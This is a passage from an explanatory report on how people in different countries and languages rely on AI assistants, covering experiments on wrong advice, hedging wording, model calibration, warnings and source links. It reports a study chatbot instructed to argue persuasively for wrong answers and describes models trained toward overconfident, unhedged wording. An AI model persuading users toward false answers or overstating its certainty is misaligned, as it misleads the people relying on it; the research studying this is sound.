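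People also felt more confident with AI. In another experiment, unpaid participants rated their confidence at an average of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and refusals again almost disappeared, falling from 35% to 1%.

Financial incentives helped a little. In the experiment with 843 people, half gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, and every question came with a reminder of this. With money at stake, participants who could ask the AI did so for 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. They declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. They still lost about 36 cents each on average, although declining every question would have cost them nothing. Participants with the same incentives but no AI lost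 about three cents.

These experiments are good evidence of overreliance, but they don't establish that trust causes it. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may trust the AI, or may see less downside to guessing once they have a plausible answer in front of them. A fluent answer might also suppress the doubt that normally makes people pause. If either the guessing or the fluency explanation is the main one, lowering trust would not address the main cause.

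The questions were also a worst case. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often got all but the hardest right, and this design does not establish whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually good. The researchers work in France and Italy, but they restricted at least three of the five experiments to people in the United States, so the results do not compare countries.

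### An advisor that keeps being wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people learn from an assistant's record, as they can in everyday use. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. On the first four, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

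Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table gives the share who adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant was sure, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
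| Participant was sure, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 American undergraduates, and the last two from an experiment with 420. The first two experiments also included a group whose chatbot was right half the time.

People became warier of a bad advisor when they could see the correct answers, but its record made no detectable difference when they couldn't. This is worrying because people mostly ask assistants about things they don't know, and may never find out whether the answer was right.

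All of these people had received instructions warning that the advisor "may not always be correct" and telling them to think critically. Jones and colleagues did not test a group without this warning, so it may have done some good. Even so, 89% of unsure participants followed a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row.

The top half of the table makes overreliance look worse than it is. The chatbot's fifth answer was right for about half of those participants, so following it was often correct. They were also so unsure of their first answer that about 40% would have switched by chance. The bottom half tests overreliance better because those participants started with the right answer, were 95% confident in it on average, and heard an argument for the wrong one.

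In the bottom half, participants who had learned that the chatbot was right four times out of four were more likely to accept its wrong fifth answer (67%) than participants who had learned nothing (38%). Their trust was a reasonable response to the evidence they had. Someone with perfectly calibrated trust in an assistant that is right 95% of the time will still often follow it when it is wrong. So a count of accepted errors can't by itself show that people in a country trust AI too much.

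### Why people follow advisors they don't trust

Participants sometimes recognised a bad advisor and followed it anyway. In the experiment in the first row of the table, people rated how likely they would be to follow the chatbot's advice in a real situation. Those whose chatbot had been wrong four times gave it 2.5 out of 7, although 61% of them had just adopted its answer. In the experiment without correct answers, people noticed that the bad chatbot made more errors than the good one, yet followed both about equally often.

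One reason may be that people were responding to the argument rather than its source. In the experiment with 420 undergraduates, some participants saw only a message from "the LLM Assistant" that gave its answer without an explanation. This message persuaded 17% of them on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the chatbot. If people had followed the chatbot only because they trusted AI, the unexplained answer should have persuaded nearly as many. The chatbot's arguments were unusual because it had been instructed to persuade, but ordinary assistants also give fluent explanations for their wrong answers.

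A hedge such as "I may be wrong" mainly affects how much a user trusts the source. It doesn't correct a persuasive but mistaken argument, and the user may still not know which step is wrong.

Some people also rely on AI for convenience, even when they consider a person more reliable. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science in the United States and had them compare human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students generally thought teaching assistants were more reliable than AI, but avoided asking them for fear of looking foolish. They used AI because it was private and always available. One reported using it "way more than I probably should", despite knowing that it made mistakes.

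Pal and colleagues' study of eight students can show that low trust and heavy use may go together, but not how common this is. It also relied on the students' own accounts of their habits. A student who uses AI constantly but checks its answers may not be overreliant. Still, if people consult AI at two in the morning because nobody else is awake, lowering their trust in it won't give them anyone else to ask.

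General personality also only weakly predicts who follows wrong advice. Jones and colleagues gave participants in their first three experiments a questionnaire that measures how easily people are persuaded. Participants who scored one standard deviation above average were only about four percentage points more likely to adopt the chatbot's answer. Most of that difference came from the questions about whether people enjoy effortful thinking. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability made no clear difference to how well people resisted wrong answers.

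Older research on automation supports the same conclusion. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See reviewed, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about machines caught more of the automation's failures than low scorers did. Shaw and Nave found the opposite for trust in AI. Both results can be right, because a person's general attitude to machines may not predict much about how they treat a chatbot, and monitoring a machine for faults is quite different from solving a puzzle with help. But a developer couldn't safely infer overreliance from a user's general tendency to trust, even if it knew this about every user.

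### Comparing countries fairly

Giving people in different countries the same questions and the same advice can produce a misleading comparison, as Schultze and Chen (2025) explain in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, because the questions may be harder for people in one country. They discuss a 2012 experiment in which Japanese students followed advice more than French students did, and were more likely to adopt it completely. The questions included the year the Empire State Building was finished and the year Marilyn Monroe died. The Japanese students' own first guesses were considerably less accurate, which suggests that the questions were harder for them. People everywhere rely more on advice when a question is hard, so the difference may have had nothing to do with Japanese culture.

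Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI. If they tested an assistant with questions about American law and found that Indians followed its advice more than Americans did, the reason might simply be that the Indians knew less about American law.

Schultze and Chen designed a task that requires almost no general knowledge. Participants played a meteorologist who estimates the yearly rainfall in unnamed regions from several imperfect measurements. They made a first estimate, saw one from a fictional colleague who had different measurements, and then made a final estimate. Participants knew that a computer had simulated the colleague to behave like an average participant, but the colleague was not presented as an AI system.

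The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a participant first estimates 800 mm, the colleague says 1,000 mm, and the participant settles on 900 mm, the weight is 0.5. The participant and the colleague had equally good information on average, so the best average weight was 0.5.

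The 149 German students gave the advice an average weight of 0.37, and the 142 Chinese students gave it 0.44. In the example, the average German student would end up at 874 mm and the average Chinese student at 888 mm. The most common response among the Germans was to ignore the colleague's advice, while among the Chinese it was to settle halfway between their own answer and the colleague's.

The Chinese students relied on advice more than the German students did, but neither group was overreliant. Both gave good advice too little weight, and the Chinese students came closer to the ideal. When both people have the same number of measurements and average them, the expected squared error of the final estimate is proportional to *w*² + (1 − *w*)², where *w* is the weight on the advice. This is lowest at 0.5. In those cases, the average weight was 0.38 for the German students and 0.44 for the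 Chinese students. Always using a weight of 0.38 would give an expected squared error about 6% above the minimum, compared with about 1% for 0.44. A message that made the Chinese students as sceptical as the Germans would have made them less accurate.

In Lee and See's terms, the Germans' reliance had better resolution than the Chinese students', meaning that it followed differences in the quality of the information more closely. The Germans gave the colleague nine percentage points more weight when the colleague had six measurements instead of three, while the Chinese students gave five points more. The Germans also relied on the colleague less when they had more measurements of their own, but the Chinese students showed no clear change. If this carried over to AI, showing people which answers are better supported would help more than lowering their reliance on all answers.

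This finding may not generalize. The participants were students in two countries, the Germans were about five years older on average, and people may respond differently to an AI system than to a simulated colleague. Schultze and Chen also cite a recent meta-analysis that found no significant relationship between a country's individualism and how much weight its people gave to advice. They point out that its studies used very different tasks, which could easily hide a real effect.

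### Managers in seven countries

Jelena Cerar, Dana Minbaeva and Phillip Nell gave 172 managers in seven countries a written scenario in which AI advised on a strategic decision (*Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making*, 2026). Managers relied on the advice more in countries with "tight" cultures, where social norms are strong and people have less freedom to depart from them. In those countries, they relied on it even more if the government endorsed AI.

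Tightness is different from trust. A manager in a tight culture might follow AI advice because she believes it, or because following an approved tool is safe at work. Copenhagen Business School's *Why do managers across countries differ in their reliance on AI?* attributes the pattern to clearly defined rules, hierarchies and norms. If that is right, a hedge from the assistant might influence her less than a sentence of guidance from her employer or government about when to check its answers.

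The result fits Huang and colleagues' survey, in which Chinese users who had more confidence in their government's handling of AI also trusted AI assistants more. Together, the two findings make it plausible that official approval of AI raises both trust in AI and reliance on it in some countries.

But the 172 managers came from seven countries, an average of only about 25 per country. More importantly, tightness is a property of countries, so the comparison has only seven cases, which also differ in wealth, language and how useful AI is at work. The measure of tightness is disputed too. *The nature and utility of cultural tightness–looseness* (2025) challenges measures of culture that rely on people's general impressions of their compatriots, and argues that a society can be tight in one area of life and loose in another.

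The study also measures reliance, not overreliance. Researchers can rarely judge a strategic decision right or wrong at the time, so relying heavily on the advice might have been sensible. The managers were also reacting to a scenario, and Shaw told Dolan that a made-up AI answer in a scenario is a poor substitute for a working chatbot that people are free to ignore. In his own experiments, people didn't open the chatbot on nearly half of the puzzles, a choice they wouldn't have in a scenario that already includes the advice.

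### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measures trust in AI in several countries and then gives people there wrong advice. The closest are by Shaw and Nave, who compared individuals but not countries, and by Schultze and Chen, who compared countries but used neither AI nor wrong advice.

As with the survey results, a difference between individuals need not hold between countries. In the Melbourne survey, Nigerians trust AI much more than Finns do, but Shaw and Nave's result doesn't establish that they also accept many more of its mistakes. Nigerians might, for example, have more practice with assistants, or fewer other people to ask.

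An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would ask people in countries such as Nigeria, India, Norway and Finland how much they trust AI, preferably some days before the test. They would then set tasks that are equally hard across countries for people working without help, and offer participants a live AI assistant that is usually right but sometimes wrong, which they would be free to ignore.

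The researchers would need to count how often people reject right answers as well as how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose Indians accepted 80% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, while Norwegians accepted 65% and 80%. The Indians would be more overreliant and the Norwegians more underreliant. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, the Indians would make about 13 errors in total over 100 questions, and the Norwegians about 25. A developer who looked only at accepted wrong answers would add the hedge for the Indians, even though they made fewer errors overall.

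## How uncertainty is expressed and understood across languages

A developer who wants its assistant to sound less certain in India or China will often have to write hedges in Hindi or Chinese. Translating English hedges isn't enough, because readers of different languages can take equivalent phrases to mean different amounts of doubt. In the most relevant study, bilingual people gave Japanese hedges less weight than English ones, so a developer could add many more hedges in Japanese and only slightly reduce users' reliance on the assistant.

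### Words for probability

Hedges are vague even in a single language. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

Translation makes this worse. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) tested the phrases that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses to describe how likely its forecasts are. They asked 110 students in London and 84 in Jinan, in eastern China, what percentage each phrase conveyed. The panel's official Chinese report had translated "unlikely" as a phrase that literally means "impossible", and half of the Chinese students gave that phrase a probability of zero.

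Even when the phrases were translated correctly, the median Chinese student took "likely" to mean 50% and "virtually certain" to mean 86.5%, both far below what the panel intended. The Chinese students' answers were on average 20 percentage points from the middle of the scale, compared with 32 for the British students. When the researchers repeated the study with people in a park in each city, the Chinese median for "likely" was again 50%. An assistant that translated "likely" word for word could therefore leave many Chinese readers thinking that its answer had only a 50% chance of being right.

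### Testing hedges in five languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how models word their answers and how people respond to the wording. They gave 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They asked each question in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, mostly using machine translations.

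Before each question, the model saw ten example questions with answers. Five came with a phrase of certainty, such as "It's definitely", and five with a phrase of uncertainty, such as "It might be". Online workers had supplied the phrases in each language. The model then had to answer the new question in the same style. The researchers used three sets of examples and collected 22,482 answers per language from each model.

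Three fluent speakers of each language then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers counted 1 and 2 as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 6 and 7 as strong. The ratings also show that literal translation can change how certain a phrase sounds. The phrase for "I think it's" counted as weak in Japanese but moderate in French and German. "It is likely" was moderate in English, but its German equivalent, *es ist wahrscheinlich*, was weak.

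GPT-4o's wording varied greatly by language. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak, compared with 4% in English. Strong phrases made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. These differences broadly match what linguists had found about how people speak these languages.

To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their languages, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?" Below each question was the beginning of an AI response, such as "I think it's...", with the answer itself hidden. Participants chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves later. Unless they already knew the capital, they could base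 this choice on little besides the wording.

Each person answered in two languages, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers across languages. If someone relies on a hedged answer more in Japanese than in English, the explanation can't be that Japanese speakers are more trusting people.

### Overreliance risk

Rathi and colleagues define the overconfidence rate as the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. They multiply it by the share of strongly worded answers that people rely on, and call the result the overreliance risk. It estimates how often a strongly worded answer will be both wrong and accepted. For GPT-4o, the calculation is:

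English: 11.26% × 66.34% = 7.47%

Japanese: 14.85% × 78.91% = 11.72%

Out of 1,000 strongly worded answers, people would accept about 75 wrong ones in English and 117 in Japanese. The other two languages fall in between.

| Language | Strongly worded answers that are wrong | Reliance on strong wording | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.26% | 66.34% | 7.47% |
| French | 15.97% | 54.54% | 8.71% |
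| German | 15.42% | 61.90% | 9.55% |
| Japanese | 14.85% | 78.91% | 11.72% |

The multiplication assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. That is reasonable in this experiment, where the answers were hidden, but in ordinary use people would recognise some of the mistakes. The English reliance rate is also an average over all three groups of bilinguals, so the table's rows do not cover exactly the same people.

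The model accounts for more of the gap in risk between English and Japanese than the readers do. If GPT-4o's strongly worded answers had been as accurate in Japanese as in English, the Japanese risk would have been 8.89%. If people had relied on strong wording no more in Japanese than in English, it would have been 9.85%. A developer worried about Japanese-speaking users would gain more from improving the model's Japanese answers than from making readers warier.

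The risk was much higher for the smallest Llama model, at 25% in English and 55% in Japanese, but Meta did not officially support Japanese in that model.

### More hedges, less effect

The bilingual participants were more willing to use a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so GPT-4o's much heavier hedging in Japanese may not make Japanese speakers rely on it less.

A made-up example shows how the two effects can cancel out. Suppose an assistant hedges 30% of its English answers, and people follow 20% of the hedged answers and 70% of the rest. They then follow 55 of every 100 answers. In Japanese the assistant hedges twice as often, in 60% of its answers, but people follow 40% of the hedged answers and 80% of the rest. They follow 56 of every 100, almost the same as in English.

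Hedges still had some effect in Japanese, where people relied less on weak wording than on strong wording, as they did in every language. The overreliance risk covers only strongly worded answers and doesn't include how often a model uses strong wording or how many hedged mistakes people accept. The published figures therefore don't establish whether GPT-4o's extra hedging in Japanese lowered the total number of accepted mistakes.

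A likely reason the same person would treat a hedge differently in two languages is that listeners interpret a phrase by comparing it with what the speaker could have said instead. *I know what you're probably going to say* (Schuster and Degen) gives an example about snow. One speaker says "probably" for chances above 75% and "almost certainly" for chances above 95%. When she says it will probably snow, a listener who knows her habits infers a chance between 75% and 95%, because she would have used the stronger phrase for anything higher. A second speaker uses the same thresholds but dislikes saying "almost certainly", so when he says it will probably snow, the chance could be anything from 75% to 100%.

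Listeners quickly adapt to how a speaker expresses uncertainty. In Schuster and Degen's experiments, people heard a speaker describe the chance of getting a gumball of a particular colour from a machine. After brief exposure to an unusually cautious or confident speaker, they changed both what they expected that speaker to say and how they interpreted the speaker's words.

Japanese speakers routinely say "I think" or "maybe", according to linguistic research that Rathi and colleagues cite. A Japanese reader may therefore treat "I think it's Tarawa" much as an English reader treats "it's Tarawa". The German results fit the same explanation, since strong wording is common in German and bilingual participants relied on it less than on strong wording in English.

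The explanation is plausible, but Rathi and colleagues didn't test it. Schuster and Degen's listeners adapted to individual speakers, not to the habits of a whole language. The bilingual participants also relied more on moderate and strong wording in Japanese, so some of them may have been more willing to use the AI's answer in Japanese, however it was phrased.

### A conflicting result from 2026

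For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of confidence in seven languages. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to each answer. Japanese readers gave strong wording lower probabilities than readers of any other language did, and they gave weak wording no higher probabilities than English readers did.

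This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people rely more on Japanese answers. How sure an assistant sounds may not determine whether people use its answer. A Japanese reader may agree that "I think" sounds unsure but use the answer anyway, because a polite speaker would say "I think" whether or not they were sure. If so, developers can't choose an assistant's hedges by asking people how confident each one sounds.

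Terranova and colleagues' panels were also very small, with seven to ten people per language after exclusions. The researchers excluded anyone who, on certain check questions, gave weak wording a maximum above 60% or strong wording a minimum below 40%. This rule would exclude careless participants, but also anyone who genuinely ignores hedges, which is the behaviour at issue. It removed one Japanese, two Chinese and three Hindi readers, but nobody from the four European languages.

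The Hindi result matters more for the user in Mumbai. Hindi and Italian readers assigned higher probabilities to the weakest wording than other groups did, so a hedge translated into Hindi may convey less doubt than the developer intended. But only seven Hindi readers remained in the study, so a developer should check the result before acting on it.

### Limits of the bilingual study

Rathi and colleagues tested models from 2024, so the accuracy figures in their calculation are probably out of date. The reliance figures may hold for longer because they depend on how people read, but they come from trivia questions with nothing at stake. A person deciding whether to combine two painkillers might pay more attention to a hedge. The participants were also bilingual online workers with advanced skills in both languages, who may read Japanese hedges differently from people who speak little English.

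The researchers had to push the models to hedge. GPT-4o produced a phrase of certainty or uncertainty in 77% of its Japanese answers but only 29% of its English ones, and the researchers excluded the rest. GPT-4o's English overconfidence rate is therefore based on fewer than a third of its English answers, and those answers may not be typical.

The study compares languages within the same people, not across societies. This makes it good evidence about wording, but it doesn't measure whether people in Japan trust AI more than people in the United States do.

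### Why models seldom hedged

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study in English, helps to explain why researchers had to force models to hedge. It tested models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. With an ordinary prompt, only about one answer in twenty contained any phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty. American participants relied on answers without such phrases nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on strongly worded ones.

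The researchers traced the lack of hedging to training on human feedback. In this training, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the public datasets the researchers examined, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. The difference is small, but a reward model trained on such data penalised hedges heavily, giving plain answers an average score of 4.03, strongly worded answers 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86.

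Raters' dislike of uncertainty pushed models of that period towards wording that users rarely questioned. The evidence is all in English, so it can't show whether Japanese or German raters would have had the same effect. Companies have also had several years to change the training methods it describes.

### Can models tell when to hedge?

A phrase that clearly conveys confidence or doubt is useful only if the assistant's answers are correct about as often as the phrase implies. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. If a model is 80% confident in a set of answers and 70% of them are correct, the gap is ten percentage points.

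In English, leading models have improved. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a gap of about 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only about 7 for GPT-5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6. Smaller models can still do badly; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a gap of 34 points.

Most models are worse calibrated in other languages than in English. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of open models on questions in over 100 languages, measuring a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. On one of the two tests, the gap between Llama 3's confidence and its accuracy was 4.6 points in English and averaged 23.1 in other languages. For Qwen3, whose developers trained it on text in 119 languages, the gap was 12.1 points in English and 13.7 in other languages. The difference between languages therefore depends heavily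 on how developers train the model.

Outside English, Llama 3 was typically underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its confidence implied. Making such a model hedge more in Hindi would have widened the gap between its wording and its accuracy.

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested two much stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Marathi, the main language of the state around Mumbai. The models answered trivia questions in English, the same questions in Marathi, and 201 questions that Marathi speakers had written about local events, then estimated the chance that their answers were right.

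| Calibration gap, in percentage points | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local questions in Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 25.5 |

Translation had no real effect on GPT-5.4 and a modest effect on Claude, but both models did much worse on questions about local knowledge. Kale cautions that the local questions differ from the trivia in other ways, and that an assistant that can search Marathi news sites might do better on them. Still, the results suggest that a user in Mumbai needs more warning when asking about city politics than when asking about paracetamol.

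In languages with less text online, a more basic problem may be that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether its answer is right. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested open models in 16 African languages, including Swahili and Amharic. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 82% of the time in English but only 60% in the African languages (chance would be 50%). A model held to its English error rate could answer only 7.6% of the questions in the African languages.

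Part of this gap may exist because the questions are harder for the models in those languages. When Grimbly compared the African languages with only the hardest English questions, on which the models were equally inaccurate, the gap almost disappeared. Whatever the cause, flagging low-confidence answers would mark many right answers and miss many wrong ones. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the leading assistants.

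Applying the same confidence threshold in every language can have unequal effects. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) examines systems that handle a request only when their confidence is high enough. With a threshold of 70%, the systems handled between 43% and 73% of requests, depending on the language. With a threshold of 95%, they handled between 15% and 53%. An assistant that hedged every answer below a fixed level of confidence would therefore probably hedge far more in some languages than in others, even if no one had decided that it should.

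### Matching the meaning of a hedge

These findings are a good reason to adapt hedges to each language, but for a different purpose than the proposal's. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time on some type of question, and the developer wants all users to understand that. Harris and colleagues' Chinese participants took "likely" to mean 50% and "very likely" to mean 70%, so the Chinese version should say "very likely". A setting based on trust would instead call for weaker wording, because people in China trust AI more than people in most countries do.

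In Hindi, the two approaches might lead to the same result. If Hindi readers interpret weak wording as more confident than English readers do, the assistant needs a weaker phrase in Hindi to convey the same doubt. But this correction would apply to messages in Hindi, wherever the reader lives and however much they trust AI. The user in Mumbai who writes in English would get the ordinary English phrase.

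A setting based on trust would probably change nothing in Japanese, because few people in Japan told the Melbourne researchers they were willing to rely on AI. Yet Japanese had the highest overreliance risk of the four languages in which Rathi and colleagues measured reliance.

A developer can match hedges across languages without knowing national levels of trust. It can show people answers with different wording, record how often they rely on each phrase, and reserve the phrases they rely on most for the answers that are most often right. Harris and colleagues recommend using more numbers in climate forecasts, but when Terranova and colleagues compared ways of getting confidence from 23 open models, the percentages the models stated were the least well calibrated, worse than their verbal hedges.

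Hedging more because a population is trusting goes beyond this matching. The developer replaces a phrase that already conveys the right amount of doubt with one that conveys more, which raises a question of honesty as well as effectiveness. It also may not work for long. If users learn an assistant's habits as quickly as Schuster and Degen's listeners learned a speaker's, they will start to discount the extra hedges, even on answers that are doubtful.

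## Experiments with warnings, hedges and pauses

Hedges make people rely on an assistant less. That helps them only if they reject many more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, and hedges and general warnings have a mixed record of achieving this. Links to sources have done better in experiments, and so have counter-arguments that appear only when a user's trust is very high.

### Hedges

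Small changes in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In Zhou and colleagues' 2024 experiments, American participants relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. That is enough to distinguish 4% from 96%, but the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise.

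Those percentages combine right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether the hedges helped. An experiment from September 2023 separated the two. 404 American adults answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most could see an AI search engine's answers, four right and four wrong. Some people saw only plain answers. For others, some answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", or an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

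In the first-person group, people accepted 56% of unhedged wrong answers and 48% of hedged ones. They rejected 8% of unhedged right answers and 11% of hedged ones. Impersonal hedges had a larger effect on both errors. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 67% to 52%, but rejection of right answers rose from 5% to 17%.

The first-person hedge had the better tradeoff, reducing overreliance by about eight points while increasing underreliance by three. But this AI was wrong half the time, and hedges on an assistant that is usually right would give users far more chances to reject a correct answer. Even with hedges, people who saw the AI's wrong answers did worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Those who saw first-person hedges were also less keen to use the system, so a developer whose assistant hedged heavily in one country might lose some users there to a competitor whose assistant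 didn't.

Moderate hedges may not lower trust. In a later experiment, 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with an AI helper that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance, whether or not the helper was accurate. A developer who added mild hedges to make people more wary could therefore increase their trust instead.

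### Confidence figures

A country-level setting could also lower the confidence percentages that an assistant displays. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) in effect tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three options for each. People guessed first, then saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 70% in one group, 80% in another and 60% in the third.

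Understating the AI's confidence by ten points reduced the benefit of its help at least as much as overstating it by the same amount. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence figures were accurate. The gain was 7.2 points when the figures were too high, because people accepted more wrong suggestions, and 6.5 points when they were too low, because people rejected more right ones.

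Only 29% of people using the underconfident AI recognised that its confidence figures were too low, and only 26% of those using the overconfident AI recognised that its figures were too high. If a developer quietly took ten points off every figure it showed in Mumbai, most users there would probably take the lower figures at face value and reject some good advice. The experiment is two years old, but better models since then don't make the result obsolete, because the researchers set the AI's accuracy themselves.

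Honest confidence figures can help, according to *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), which tested six aids on people planning meals for someone with diabetes. Confidence levels made people's decisions more accurate and took little reading. There were only 18 people per aid, so the results can suggest what works but are weaker grounds for ruling anything out.

### Warnings about the assistant as a whole

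Li and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with a warning. They told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and during a practice phase gave them feedback on each answer and on the AI's overall performance. About three quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognised the poor calibration.

People who learned that the AI was overconfident overcorrected. They followed fewer of its wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones, and their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell, although the AI was still right 70% of the time. They seem to have taken its inflated confidence percentages as a sign that its answers were poor.

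Research on false news has similarly found that general warnings about false stories also make people less likely to believe true ones. A line at the bottom of every chat saying that the assistant can make mistakes is a general warning too, because it applies equally to good and bad answers. It may also be easy to ignore, since most of the unsure participants in Jones and colleagues' study followed a bad chatbot despite such a warning.

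Warnings work better when they include the AI's accuracy rate. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had people read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Only some participants knew the AI's accuracy rate.

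People who used the worst AI without seeing the figure did worse than they had done by themselves. Those who saw the figure relied on the AI less and did no worse than they had alone. The best AI improved people's guesses, and they relied on it about equally, whether or not they knew how good it was. So the disclosure reduced reliance on bad advice without reducing reliance on good advice, which Li and colleagues' warning failed to do.

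Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute this to people having assumed that the AI was decent, so that the figure changed their behaviour only when the AI was worse than that. If that also holds for assistants, showing every user the same honest figure would most affect those who expect too much, in any country, and the developer wouldn't need to know who they were. But an assistant's accuracy varies by subject, so a useful disclosure would have to vary too.

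### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a way to reduce both kinds of error. They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight responses from a fictional assistant, half of them wrong. Some responses gave only the answer, and others added an explanation, three links to sources or both.

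| Response contained | Agreed with wrong answers | Disagreed with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Answer and sources | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people agree more with the assistant whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources to a bare answer cut agreement with wrong answers by ten points and disagreement with right answers by six.

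Real assistants nearly always explain their answers, so the second and fourth rows are the more realistic comparison. Between those rows, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six points and disagreement with right ones by about two. The gain is modest, but it came without the usual increase in rejected good advice.

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided. The assistant's mistakes therefore often matched what people already believed.

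Participants opened a link on only about a quarter of the questions that had them, but this apparently made a difference. Forty-five wrote that they had gone against the assistant when its sources contradicted it. Others treated the presence of links as a sign of quality. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and usually accurate. An assistant that cited irrelevant pages could gain credibility from them without giving users a real way to check its answers.

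People also agreed less with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve wrong explanations did. In one, the assistant answered "yes" to the question about Brazil but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. This result is weaker than the one about sources, because the researchers didn't add the contradictions deliberately and the three questions may differ from the rest in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that assistants could highlight inconsistencies for users.

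### Asking users to think first

Answering before seeing an AI's suggestion doesn't protect people very well from wrong suggestions. Everyone in Chen and colleagues' meal-planning experiment first answered alone. When their answer was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong, they changed to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases. The experiment had no group that skipped the first step, so answering first may still have helped somewhat.

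The more demanding prompts in that experiment did no better. One group answered questions from the AI meant to make them reflect on its suggestion, and another entered their own level of confidence, but neither group became significantly more accurate. Chen and colleagues think the reflective questions may have overloaded people, which is plausible because participants had to make twenty decisions about carbohydrates in a row.

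Asking people to reconsider can even increase their reliance on AI. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make people's confidence more accurate when predicting others' incomes. Their methods included asking people to think of reasons they might be wrong, having them treat the decision as a bet, and telling them how well their confidence had matched their results. In a test without AI, thinking of reasons and getting feedback each brought confidence closer to accuracy, but people found thinking of reasons tiring and liked it less.

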